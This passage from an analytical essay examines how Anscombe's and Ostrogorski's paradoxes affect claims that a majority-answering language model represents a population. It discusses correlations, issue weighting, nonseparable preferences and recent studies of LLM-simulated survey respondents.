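The usual measures would expose Anscombe's paradox only if the groups happened to separate people who agree with most of the majority's answers from people who don't. Suppose Persons 1, 2 and 3 in the five-person example are women and Persons 4 and 5 are men. The majority's answers then match a third of the women's answers and all of the men's, which should prompt a closer look. But if Persons 1 and 4 are the women, the majority's answers match 67% of the women's answers and 56% of the men's. Both groups seem reasonably well served,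 although three of the five people still disagree with most of the answers.

A model could even achieve distributional pluralism for every group and every question without anyone having checked how the answers combine within a person.

### What correlations add

After marginal distributions, the next step is to look at questions in pairs. A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the answers to two questions go together. It is 0 if knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict her answer to the other, and 1 if the two answers always match.

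The totals for two questions limit how many people can say Yes to both, but don't determine the exact number. If 60% of people say Yes to each question, the share who say Yes to both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In the five-person example, it is 40% for every pair of questions, which gives a correlation of about 0.17. In the two camps, it is 60%, which gives a correlation of 1.

Correlations tell us how much agreement shares vary between people. Let *m*ⱼ be the fraction of people who agree with the majority on issue *j*, and *m*ⱼₖ the fraction who agree with it on both *j* and *k*. The variance of the agreement shares, which is the square of their standard deviation σ, is

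σ² = (1/*t*²) × [Σ *m*ⱼ(1 − *m*ⱼ) + 2 Σ (*m*ⱼₖ − *m*ⱼ*m*ₖ)],

where the first sum runs over the issues and the second over the pairs of issues. The first sum needs only the totals. The second is larger when people who agree with the majority on one issue tend to agree with it on others. For the five-person example σ is 0.33, and for the two camps it is 0.49. So a measure that includes correlations can tell these two populations apart.

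It still can't detect the paradox in general, because it can't distinguish Farid's group from Ana's. On any two questions in Farid's group, which has the opinions of the five-person example, two people agree with the majority on both, one agrees only on the first, one only on the second, and one on neither. The counts are the same for every pair of questions in Ana's group. The two groups therefore have the same totals, the same correlations and the same σ, but two people agree with the majority on most questions in Farid's group and four do in Ana's. The groups differ only when we look at all three questions at once. In Farid's group, two people agree with the majority on all three and nobody disagrees on all three. In Ana's group, one person agrees on all three and one disagrees on all three.

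Anscombe's paradox depends on the *median* agreement share, which is the agreement share of the middle person when we line people up from least to most agreement. With an odd number of people and issues, the paradox occurs exactly when the median is below one half. The totals give us the mean agreement share, M, and adding the correlations gives us the standard deviation, but they don't determine the median, which is 1/3 in Farid's group and 2/3 in Ana's. To find the median, we need the *joint distribution*, which records how often each complete combination of answers occurs, or the individual respondents' answers.

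### A partial test from correlations

The mean M and standard deviation σ can sometimes rule the paradox out, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. If M − σ is greater than one half, most people agree with most of the majority's answers.

To see why, let *g* be M − 1/2, and suppose that a share *a* of the people agree with the majority on half the issues or fewer. On average, these people are at least *g* below the mean. The others must balance them, so on average they are at least *ag*/(1 − *a*) above it. The variance must then be at least

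*a* × *g*² + (1 − *a*) × (*ag*/(1 − *a*))² = *g*² × *a*/(1 − *a*).

If *a* is one half or more, then *a*/(1 − *a*) is at least 1, so σ must be at least *g*. So if σ is smaller than *g*, fewer than half the people agree with the majority on half the issues or fewer, and Anscombe's paradox can't occur however we treat ties. The same inequality limits how many people can be dissatisfied. For example, if M is 0.65 and σ is 0.1, at most 31% of people can agree with the majority on half the issues or fewer.

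This test covers some populations that the rule of three-fourths does not. Suppose there are many issues, each with a 70% majority, and the average correlation between agreeing with the majority on one issue and on another is 0.1. Then σ is about 0.14 and M − σ is about 0.56, so there is no paradox, although M is below 0.75. The test would rule out a paradox at any average correlation below about 0.19. But with 60% majorities, the average correlation would have to be below about 0.04, so the test will seldom help with closely divided issues.

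Failing the test proves nothing, since M − σ is about 0.27 in both Farid's group and Ana's. The argument also works for any fixed set of answers if the mean agreement share replaces M, so a developer can apply it to a model that departs from the majority view on some issues.

### Better totals without better correlations

Williams and colleagues showed that, in practice too, matching the totals does not guarantee matching the correlations. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious values, to compare models' answers with those of ten subgroups of respondents, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They tested two methods. OpinionGPT fine-tunes a small language model separately for each subgroup on posts from online forums where its members answer questions. *Persona prompting* instructs the same underlying model to answer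 as a member of the subgroup.

OpinionGPT matched the marginal distributions better than persona prompting for eight of the ten subgroups. But when Williams and colleagues compared the correlations between questions with those in the real data, OpinionGPT scored only 0.090 and persona prompting 0.158. Two random halves of the real respondents scored 0.999 against each other, so both methods did very badly. When the questions were grouped into twelve topics, persona prompting rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell to about zero. For individual questions, however, the typical error in each correlation was slightly smaller for OpinionGPT, at 0.638 against 0.679. The study therefore supports persona prompting less firmly than it supports the claim that better marginal distributions don't guarantee better correlations.

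We couldn't put these correlations into the partial test because they are between subgroup averages, not individuals' answers. The two kinds of correlation can be very different. Suppose that 55% of people in one country and 45% in an equally large one support each of two policies, and that within each country the two opinions are unrelated. The national averages are perfectly correlated, but the correlation between individuals' answers is only 0.01. Williams and colleagues had to use averages because they sampled each answer separately, so no simulated person answered two questions. They acknowledge that this loses information, and suggest letting the model answer a whole survey in sequence so that researchers can compare individuals.

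### Comparing complete respondents

Several studies from the second half of 2026 make comparisons of this kind. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) demonstrates the blind spot most clearly. It compares a language model fine-tuned on one survey question at a time with a system that also learns from complete questionnaires. In that system, one model estimates how often people choose each answer, and another proposes complete sets of answers. The system then adjusts how often each set appears until the totals for each answer match the first model's estimates.

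Huang and colleagues tested both approaches on a European survey of personal values, in countries that neither had seen. Both had an error of 0.014 on single questions, so a standard score would have ranked them as equals. On complete sets of answers to related questions, the single-question model's error was 0.039 and the other system's was 0.009. The better system trained on the linked answers of 28,268 real people, which a developer may not have. But in a smaller trial with 1,000 people, it still halved the error on complete sets without any loss on single questions.

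Kumagae and Kaneko measured how well simulated respondents cover the range of real ones. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers to 100 questions. They compared the distances between these pairs with the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. On their scale, a score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real people as another real sample would be, and higher scores are worse.

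| | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Real totals and pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The last two rows are statistical baselines that involve no language model. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people, so it is not surprising that the language models did worse. Most of the six language models were also small or inexpensive, and some stronger ones did better, though none matched the baseline with correlations.

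The two baselines are more useful for comparing kinds of data. Both reproduce the totals, so a standard score could barely distinguish them from each other or from real people. Adding correlations removes about three-quarters of the shortfall on the first survey and nearly two-thirds on the second, so correlations provide much, but not all, of the information missing from the totals. Part of the remaining shortfall could be estimation error, since Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the correlations to fewer respondents than there were questions in about half of the groups.

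Even a perfect score on this scale wouldn't rule out Anscombe's paradox, because the paradox depends on how many people of each kind there are. A perfect score means that every real person has a close match, but not that each kind of person is present in the right proportion.

### Could simulated respondents replace real ones?

A developer without access to people's individual answers might use a language model to generate an artificial population and check it for the paradox. The evidence so far suggests that this would be unreliable and that some common methods would tend to hide the paradox.

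According to Kumagae and Kaneko, most earlier work asks a model each question separately, which in effect pairs a simulated person's answers at random. The simulated people's opinions are therefore unrelated, except for differences between the groups that the prompts describe. If we drew answers at random to match the totals in Farid's group, about 65% of the simulated people would mostly agree with the majority, compared with 40% of the real ones. Adding more questions would raise the simulated share further, because unrelated opinions are one of the patterns that don't produce the paradox.

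Giving the model a full description of each person can cause the opposite error. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The simulated people's answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model they tested, had the highest figure on both measures.

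A population whose opinions all follow from party membership resembles the two camps in the table above, where the larger camp always agrees with the majority. The paradox requires people who agree with one another on few issues, and Bang and colleagues found that these simulations don't have enough such people. Raising the models' randomness or telling them to avoid stereotypes reduced the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person inconsistent. In one test, a simulated person's answers on two occasions matched only 33% to 59% as reliably as a real person's. Bang and colleagues' method, which gives each simulated person lasting departures from the party line, came closer to real people, though its errors were still larger than the differences between two human samples.

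Simulated answers can also get the majority view wrong. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, on 20 two-answer questions from five Pew surveys. In one survey, 33.5% of people said that men and women are similar in their approach to parenting, but the model predicted 57.0%, turning a minority into a majority. Among men who described their values as traditional, it predicted that 16% would consider men and women similar in workplace abilities, but 56% did.

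For two sets of three questions, Wu and Xiao generated each simulated person's answers in two orders. The two orders produced different combinations of answers, so the model's predictions don't describe any single population. The result of a check for the paradox could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of question order. This evidence covers only one version of one model and a small, selected set of questions.

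Results from a broader range of models are a little more encouraging. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete a 68-question workplace survey that 263 people had answered. Their combined similarity measure covers totals, correlations and other relationships between answers. The best model scored 0.81, and a statistical method based on other respondents' totals and correlations scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people the models imitated scored 0.89. But a simple classifier could tell the simulated samples from the real one almost perfectly, and the simulated people used a narrower range of the answer scale. The models reproduced many general relationships in the data, which is useful for planning a survey but doesn't establish that they would put the right number of people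 on each side of one half.

### Counting the people who mostly agree

A direct test needs a survey in which the same people answered all the questions. We ask the model those questions, compare its answers with each respondent's, and calculate

(number of respondents who agree with the model on more than half the questions) / (number of respondents).

The result is 40% for Farid's group, 60% for the two camps and 80% for Ana's group, but the standard score is 0.6 for all three.

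Suitable data for the test already exist. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* draws on 15 Pew polls, each with about 100 questions and typically thousands of respondents. It combines individual responses into a distribution for each question before comparing them with the model, whereas the test uses the individual responses directly. Wu and Xiao took linked answers from this collection, which shows that researchers can recover which opinions each person held together. The comparison has to stay within one poll unless we can identify the same people in another.

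Many of the questions have more than two answers, so we must first divide the answers into two sides, for instance by counting "a great deal" and "a fair amount" as Yes. It is best to choose this division and the list of questions before seeing the model's answers, because both can affect the result. If the model's answer to a question varies, we can ask repeatedly and use its most common answer. If it declines to take a side, we can leave that question out for everyone and report how many we dropped.

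We should also report how many respondents agree with the model on exactly half the questions and on fewer than half. If more people are below half than above it, the model's answers lack majority support. If its answers are also the majority view on every question, this is both Anscombe's paradox and the strict form of Ostrogorski's. To detect the broad form, we must also compare the model's answers with rival sets of answers. A long survey has too many possible rivals to try them all, but we can easily compare two actual models by counting how many respondents agree more with each one.

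Most polls weight respondents to correct for groups that are over- or under-represented, and the test should use the same weights. A sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points for results near 50%, and weighting usually increases that margin. So if 48% of the sample mostly agreed with a model, we couldn't tell whether most of the population did. A result of 40% would be strong evidence that most people disagree with the model on at least half of those questions.

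## Does the result depend on which questions are counted and how much each matters?

The share of people who mostly agree with a model depends on the list of questions as well as on people's opinions. In Farid's group, three of the five users disagree with most of the majority's answers. The developer could make that result disappear by asking about assisted dying twice, in slightly different words.

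### Asking the same question twice

Here is the five-person example with a second copy of the first issue, which everyone answers in the same way as the original.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 1 again | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Agreement share | Vote on the majority profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2/4 | Abstains |
| Person 2 | No | No | Yes | No | 1/4 | Against |
| Person 3 | No | No | No | Yes | 1/4 | Against |
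| Person 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4/4 | For |
| Person 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4/4 | For |

The majority profile used to lose 3 to 2. Although nobody has changed their mind, it now ties 2 to 2, with Person 1 abstaining. With a third copy, Person 1 would match it on three of the five questions, and it would win 3 to 2.

Repeating questions can also create the paradox. When we added two unanimous issues to the five-person example, everyone agreed with at least three of the majority's five answers. If we instead ask each of the three divisive questions three times and each unanimous one once, Persons 1, 2 and 3 agree with the majority on five of the eleven questions and disagree on six, so Anscombe's paradox occurs.

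Few surveys repeat a question exactly, but it is often unclear what counts as one issue. A survey could include one question about assisted dying, or separate questions for terminal illness, disability and mental illness. If most people answer all three the same way, including them is close to asking one question three times.

### Consensus questions and contested ones

Adding questions on which everyone agrees tends to hide Anscombe's paradox. If a person disagrees with the majority on *d* of *t* questions, she will agree with it on most of the list once we add more than 2*d* − *t* unanimous questions. The value of 2*d* − *t* is 1 for Persons 1, 2 and 3, so adding one unanimous question turns them from opponents into abstainers, and adding two turns them into supporters.

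A severe case of the paradox takes more unanimous questions to remove. In the population of 101 people where 51 disagree with the majority on 50 of 51 issues, the paradox remains after adding 48 unanimous questions and disappears with the 49th.

The extra questions needn't be unanimous. If the average majority M is 0.6 on a list of contested questions, adding an equal number of questions with 90% majorities raises it to 0.75. The rule of three-fourths then excludes Anscombe's paradox, however the answers are distributed among individuals. A developer could therefore truthfully report that most people agree with most of a model's answers, even though the result depends on questions such as whether slavery was wrong.

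Keeping only contested questions has the opposite effect. It pushes M towards one half, which makes the paradox more likely and allows it to be more severe. Close votes don't guarantee the paradox, since every vote in Ana's group was also 3 to 2.

Neither list is neutral. Someone who wants to know whether a model shares her basic values has reason to include questions on which nearly everyone agrees, but those questions are poor evidence of how well the model handles disagreement.

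A critic can exploit the choice of questions too. If any rival profile beats the majority's in a package vote, a critic who keeps only the questions where the two profiles differ will find Anscombe's paradox. A rule fixed in advance would limit both kinds of selection. It might include every two-answer question in a given poll on which neither answer had more than 60% support.

### Weights that everyone shares

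Repeating a question is a crude way of giving it more *weight*. A more direct way is to assign each issue a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A person's weighted agreement with a profile is the total weight of the issues on which they match. She supports the profile if her weighted agreement is above one half and opposes it if it is below one half. If each of the *t* issues has weight 1/*t*, weighted agreement is the ordinary agreement share.

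Baharav and colleagues first consider weights that are the same for everyone, as when a policy-maker decides how important each issue is. In the five-person example, such weights change the result only if one issue carries at least half the total. With weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, any two issues outweigh the third, so Persons 1, 2 and 3 still oppose the majority profile. With 60%, 20% and 20%, the first issue alone decides how everyone votes, and the majority profile wins by 3 to 2.

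Even if the majority profile loses, there is always a profile that has at least as many supporters as opponents and matches the majority on issues carrying more than half the weight. In the unweighted five-person example, one such profile is Yes, Yes, No, which differs from the majority on one issue and is supported by four of the five people.

To prove that such a profile always exists, Baharav and colleagues consider every profile that matches the majority on issues carrying over half the weight. They average the lead of supporters over opponents across these profiles, counting those closer to the majority's more heavily, and show that the average is never negative. So at least one profile must have no fewer supporters than opponents. They couldn't replace a heavy issue with several equal copies and apply the older, unweighted result, because the profile it produced might answer Yes to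 one copy and No to another.

### Weights that differ from person to person

People often disagree about which issues matter. Baharav and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew study that found large partisan differences on this in the United States. They also mention Smartvote, a voting advice service that accounts for how important each issue is to the user.

Personal weights can remove the paradox in Farid's group. Farid, Grace and Hana each agree with the majority on only one question. If each of them gives that question 60% of their weight and the other two 20% each, their weighted agreement is 0.6, and all five users support the majority profile. But if the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, their weighted agreement is only 0.4, so these three still oppose the majority profile even though they agree with it on the question they care about most.

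Weights can reduce support for the majority profile just as much in Ana's group. Ben, Chloe and Dev each disagree with the majority on only one question. If each gives 60% of their weight to that question, all three oppose the profile, and its support falls from four people to one.

For a language model, the weights could be based on how often people ask about each issue. If most of Farid's questions are about assisted dying, the model will agree with him most of the time, even though it disagrees with him on most issues. But people may care a great deal about an issue they seldom discuss with a model.

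With personal weights, the paradox can occur even when every issue has a large majority. Suppose there are ten issues and ten equal groups of people. Each group says No to a different issue and Yes to the other nine. It gives 55% of its weight to the issue it rejects and 5% to each of the others. Yes wins every issue by 90% to 10%, but everyone's weighted agreement with the result is only 45%, so the whole population opposes it.

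Baharav and colleagues restore the rule of three-fourths by measuring majorities in weight instead of people, so the majority's answer is whichever has more total weight behind it. In the ten-group population this is No on every issue, by 55 to 45, and everyone supports the resulting profile. Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majority's answers match at least three-quarters of the combined weight. The proof is the earlier counting argument, using matched weight instead of matching answers.

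When people weight the issues differently, a profile with enough support is no longer guaranteed to be close to the majority's. Baharav and colleagues describe a family of examples whose smallest member has 19 people and three issues. Four people say Yes to everything and weight the issues equally. The other fifteen form three groups of five. Each group says No to a different issue, gives it 60% of its weight, and gives the other two 20% each. Yes has the majority on every issue, whether we count people (14 to 5) or add up their weights (about 3.3 to 3). But those fifteen people oppose the profile Yes, Yes, Yes, because each disagrees with it on the issue that carries 60% of their weight. Any profile with at least as many supporters as opponents must take the minority's side on at least two of the three issues.

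A profile may have to depart from the majority on some issues to have at least as many supporters as opponents, and how far depends on the weight of the heaviest issue. For any profile, either it or its opposite has at least as many supporters as opponents. Suppose we divide the issues into two sets of nearly equal average weight, and take the majority's answers on one set and the minority's on the other. Either this profile or its opposite has enough support, and at worst it departs from the majority on the heavier set. If no issue carries more than 10% of the average weight, the heavier set carries at most 55%. If one issue carries 90%, the profile may have to depart from the majority on that issue. In Baharav and colleagues' examples with one such heavy issue, the side with more weight on that issue has fewer people, so the conflict comes from letting a few people with strong feelings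 outvote a larger number with weaker ones.

### Views that do not add up issue by issue

Even with weights, we still assume that we can judge how much a person likes a profile by adding up the issues one at a time. That works only if her preferences are *separable*, meaning that the answer she wants on one issue doesn't depend on the answers to others. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of someone who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. If she has to vote on the ham before she knows about the pineapple, she has no clear way to decide.

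Suppose a town can afford two new buildings, and three residents each want a different two.

| | Pool | Library | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resident 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resident 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The town votes for all three and goes bankrupt, the outcome everyone wanted least. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018) credits the political scientists Lacy and Niou with showing that a winning combination can be every voter's last choice. Agreement shares don't reveal the problem, because each resident agrees with two of the three decisions. If residents had voted the same way but had separable preferences and cared equally about each building, building all three would be everyone's close second choice.

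A user's opinion on one issue can depend on what happens on another. For example, she might favour lighter sentences for drug possession only if the government also pays for more treatment. A model that supports lighter sentences but opposes paying for more treatment matches one of her two answers, yet she may like this combination less than any other.

Evidence is mixed on how common nonseparable preferences are. *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* reports a telephone survey in Franklin County, Ohio, which found that much of the public had such preferences on a wide range of issues. But according to *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare for families with children. Both could be true if many people have nonseparable preferences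 on some issues but most preferences are separable.

Nonseparable preferences also make survey answers less stable. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) reports two experiments in which these preferences explained why people's answers changed with the order of the questions, while political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not. A person's agreement share with a model could therefore depend partly on the order of the survey questions.

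### A winning combination that nobody chose

None of the three residents voted for all three buildings. This is a small case of what Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in a 1998 paper of the same name, called the *paradox of multiple elections*, in which the winning combination receives the fewest votes of any. In the town, it ties for fewest with the other combinations that nobody chose. A draft of the paper has an example with 13 voters and three issues in which the winner is the only one of the eight combinations with no votes.

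Nine of those 13 voters agree with two of the three winning answers, so Anscombe's paradox doesn't occur. It does occur in the five-person example, even though the majority profile is the most common combination there. Knowing whether anybody holds the majority profile therefore doesn't reliably show whether most people agree with most of it.

Brams and colleagues found that none of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County chose the winning side on all 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. This is unsurprising, because there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 questions Yes or No. A model that takes the majority view on a long list of issues will probably match nobody exactly, and that alone is hardly a reason to object to it.

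Shorter lists are more informative. Three of the propositions would have let the state borrow money for environmental projects. The winning combination in Los Angeles County was Yes, No, Yes, but fewer than 6% of voters chose it, while 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three. Similarly, in 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both.

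Brams and colleagues caution that the paradox doesn't show that most voters would prefer another combination. A ballot shows a voter's first choice, if they voted sincerely, but not how they would rank the other combinations.

### Majority answers that contradict one another

The residents' pattern of votes can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the three questions are whether the government should spend more, whether it should avoid raising taxes, and whether it should avoid borrowing more. Suppose also that the government has no other source of money. Nobody can consistently answer Yes to all three, and none of the three people does. But Yes wins each question by two to one, so a model that gave the majority's answers would contradict itself.

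This is a discursive dilemma, like the earlier case of the judges and the contract. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) gives a general definition that covers both cases. Under this definition, a paradox occurs when each person's answers obey a consistency rule but the majority's answers break it.

Grandi also proves that majorities are guaranteed to obey such a rule exactly when it is equivalent to a set of requirements that each link at most two issues. With an odd number of people, more than half give the majority's answer to one question and more than half give the majority's answer to another, so at least one person gives both. If the two answers were incompatible, that person would have contradicted herself. For example, the majority can't hold that all killing is wrong but capital punishment isn't, unless some individual does too. With three questions,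 there may be nobody in all three majorities, so majority answers about spending, taxes and borrowing can contradict each other even if no individual's do.

A discursive dilemma can occur without Anscombe's paradox. In the budget example, each of the three people agrees with two of the majority's three answers. But Grandi shows that Ostrogorski's paradox fits the same definition. In the five-person example, we could add a fourth question that asks whether the person said Yes to most of the first three. The majority answers are then Yes to the first three questions and No to the fourth, a combination that no consistent person would give.

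*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), which uses an older name for the dilemma, notes that it is unavoidable under mild assumptions. The dilemma may be a more conspicuous flaw in a model than Anscombe's paradox, because one user can expose a contradiction by asking three questions, while detecting Anscombe's paradox requires knowing how other people would answer.

### Questions with more than two answers

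Disagreement with a model becomes much more common when questions have three or more answers and no answer has a majority. Suppose the leading answer to each of eleven questions has 40% support and people's opinions on different questions are unrelated. About 75% of people will then disagree with the leading answers on most questions. This is less surprising than Anscombe's paradox, because most people already disagree with the leading answer to any single question. The strict form of Ostrogorski's paradox also has no single opposite profile here, since a person can reject an answer in favour of any of several others.

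Abstention can act as a third answer. If voters can only answer Yes or No on two issues, the winning combination can't be the least popular one. But Brams and colleagues show that if people may abstain, Yes can win both votes although nobody voted Yes twice. On each of the Los Angeles propositions, between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters abstained. For the three environmental measures, the most popular combination depended on which of two ways of counting abstentions was used.

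Graded answers show how strongly people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median is the natural counterpart of the majority's answer, because no other number has a smaller total distance from everyone's answers. If we replace each Yes in the five-person example with 10 and each No with 0, the median is 10 on every issue. Persons 1, 2 and 3 are each a total of 20 points from the medians but only 10 points from 0 on every issue, so the paradox still occurs. If people answer 6 and 4 instead, the same three people are still closer to 4 on every issue than to the medians, but only by two points. These two populations would look identical if we counted only Yes and No answers.

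## Does a model that matches every majority represent the population?

The claim that a majority-taking model represents a population rests on a short argument:

1. The model gives the majority's answer on each issue.
2. A model that gives the majority's answer on an issue represents the population on that issue.
3. A model that represents the population on each issue represents it overall.

Real models give the majority's answer only some of the time, but suppose that one always does. The argument that this model represents the population then depends on whether the majority's answer on a single issue represents everyone, and on whether representation on single issues adds up to representation overall.

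### From single issues to the whole

Something can be true of every part and false of the whole. Nurmi groups both paradoxes with Simpson's paradox from statistics, as mistakes about parts and wholes. In his example of Simpson's paradox, 33% of people in Evanston who received a treatment for the common cold recovered, compared with 30% of untreated people. In Chicago, the figures were 50% and 47%. Yet in the two cities together, only 37.5% of treated people recovered, compared with 42.5% of untreated people. Three-quarters of the treated people lived in Evanston, where recovery was less common with or without the treatment.

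Farid's group shows a similar reversal. On each of the three questions, most of the five users agree with the model, but most of the users each disagree with it on two of the three questions. So if a model represents a group when most members agree with it, it can represent the group on every issue without representing it overall.

The step from single issues to the whole is valid for some other meanings of "represent". If it means agreeing with as many people as possible, a model that does this on each issue also has the most total agreement, because the total is the sum over the issues. But the argument works only if "represent" keeps the same meaning throughout. If a developer means total agreement and readers take the conclusion to mean that most people agree with most of the answers, the meaning has shifted unnoticed and the argument doesn't support what the readers conclude.

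### Six meanings of "represents"

| What "the model represents the population" could mean | Does the majority profile satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| It gives the majority's answer on every issue | Always, by definition |
| No other profile matches more of the population's individual answers | Always |
| More people agree with it on over half the issues than disagree with it on over half | Sometimes (not in Anscombe's paradox) |
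| It loses no package vote | Sometimes (not in the broad Ostrogorski paradox) |
| Its answers divide in the same proportions as the population's | Never, unless everyone agrees on every issue |
| People have authorised it to answer for them and can hold it to account | Never because of its answers alone |

A profile that loses no package vote also has majority support, apart from ties, because its opposite is one of the rivals it beats. But a profile with majority support can still lose a package vote. In the example with five people and five issues, everyone agreed with the majority profile on most issues, yet it lost to another profile.

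A model that always gives the same answer can't reflect a division of opinion. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model whose answers are concentrated on one position may be entirely appropriate if the population strongly agrees.

Authorisation and accountability, unlike the other meanings of representation, don't depend on the model's answers. Voters choose a legislator to act for them, and they can choose somebody else at the next election. A legislator who disagrees with me on most issues still represents me in this sense, but a stranger who shares all my opinions does not. A model that matches every majority doesn't either, unless people can appoint and remove it.

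Matsusaka (2026) makes a related distinction between two measures of how well legislators represent citizens. *Congruence* is how close legislators' positions are to what citizens want. *Responsiveness* is how much those positions vary with citizens' preferences, and it is zero if legislators ignore those preferences. A model could be congruent with public opinion on the day of a survey because its training data happened to match that opinion. If opinion then changed, the model's answers would stay the same until the developer retrained it. One match is therefore weak evidence that the public influences the model.

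### Does the majority's answer represent people on one issue?

If 51% of people want the voting age to be 16 and 49% don't, the model's answer is Yes, just as it would be if 99% wanted the change. This answer doesn't seem to represent the 49%, except in the sense that they belong to a group whose majority it matches.

Defenders of majority rule have a good answer to this when the group must make one decision. A country can have only one voting age, so somebody has to lose, and it seems fairer for the smaller side to lose. But a model that discusses the voting age doesn't set it. It could tell each user that opinion is divided, so the main reason for making the minority accept the majority's answer is much weaker.

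Even when everyone accepts majority rule, it may be unclear which majority to follow. Nurmi describes a country with 100 voters and nine members of parliament. On one proposal, 64 of the voters say Yes. Six members each have five supporters who say Yes and six who say No. The other three members' supporters all say Yes. If each member follows the majority of their own supporters, parliament votes No by six to three. Nurmi thinks the right outcome depends on whether members should represent the whole people or only those who elected them.

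If we replace the nine members with nine countries, a developer faces the same choice. Most users overall answer Yes, but in six of the nine countries most users answer No. This conflict needs only one issue, so it can arise even when neither Anscombe's nor Ostrogorski's paradox is possible.

A question with only two answers also doesn't show how large a change people want. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked Americans to choose among seven policies on each of twelve issues, from far left to far right. On a typical issue, about 45% chose a policy more extreme than either party's usual position, and only 18% chose the middle one. A model that says taxes on the wealthy should rise would match both someone who wants a small increase and someone who wants an enormous one, though they might not feel equally well represented.

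Broockman also accepts that matching public opinion isn't the only standard for a representative, since people's preferences may be unwise. A representative who tried to serve people's interests instead would sometimes have to disagree with the majority. This objection to matching public opinion applies to human delegates as much as to a model.

The paradoxes don't show that the majority's answer is a bad choice on a single issue. If the model must give everyone the same Yes or No, no other answer agrees with more people. But agreeing with the most people on each issue is a modest sense of "represents", and a developer who relies on it should say that this is the sense they mean.

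### The defence from total agreement

The best defence of the majority-taking model extends this modest claim to the whole list of issues. Let *m*ⱼ be the share of people who hold the majority's answer on issue *j*, so that *m*ⱼ ≥ 1 − *m*ⱼ. The proof takes two lines:

- On issue *j*, any profile matches a share of either *m*ⱼ or 1 − *m*ⱼ of the people, and neither is more than *m*ⱼ.
- Adding over the issues, no profile's total can exceed Σ *m*ⱼ, which is the majority profile's total.

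In the five-person example, the majority profile matches 9 of the 15 answers and its opposite matches 6.

Political scientists use the same measure. In *The Delegate Paradox* (2018), Ahler and Broockman apply it to members of the US Congress and call it *mean issue agreement*. A politician who takes the majority's side on every issue gets the highest possible score, and they call this politician the *best issue delegate*.

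This defence holds in every population, however people's opinions on different issues are related. It is also a sensible reply to Farid, Grace and Hana. If the model reversed all its answers, they would gain three matches in total, but Ivan and Julia would lose six.

However, the defence depends on a match being worth the same whoever gets it. Ivan's third match counts as much as Farid's second, even though a second match would move Farid from mostly disagreeing with the model to mostly agreeing with it. If the model answered Yes, Yes, No, it would lose one match in total, but the number of users who mostly agree with it would rise from two to four.

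Fritsch and Wattenhofer give a larger example with nine voters and seven issues. The majority profile matches 39 of the 63 answers, but only four voters agree with it on most issues. Another profile, which takes the minority's side on two issues, matches 37 answers, and eight voters agree with it on most issues. Anyone who cares even slightly about how widely agreement is spread might accept two fewer matches so that four more voters agree on most issues.

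The majority profile can have the highest total agreement with the population and still not agree with it much. If every issue splits 51 to 49, it matches only 51% of the population's answers. No other profile matches more, so it is the most representative one by this measure, but it still doesn't represent the population well.

### Three more replies

Anscombe's paradox doesn't require a vote on whole packages of answers. Farid disagrees with two of the model's three answers whether or not anybody asks him to choose between models. A defender could still say that it doesn't matter which package would win, because nobody votes on a model as a package, and a committee that loses a real vote does have a problem that a model does not. But people and institutions do choose whole models. A school that adopts an assistant can't take one model's answer about assisted dying and another's about the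 voting age.

People may not choose between models by counting matching answers. Drutman's figures on four political topics suggest that the number of matches affects how people vote but doesn't fully determine it. Among Americans who agreed with the Democrats on three of the four, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 54.2% to 21%. Among those who agreed with the Republicans on three of the four, Trump led by 70.2% to 4.4%, a lead about twice as large. Drutman thinks that voters give more weight to the issues on which they agree with Republicans. People choosing a model would also consider its price and how well it works, so a package vote is better evidence of which answers they prefer than of which product they would buy.

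Another reply is that a user sees only one answer at a time. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) similarly point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that measures of pluralism assess a model's whole set of responses, but each user sees only the responses in their own conversation. If a user asks one question and leaves, the model's answers to other questions can't disappoint them.

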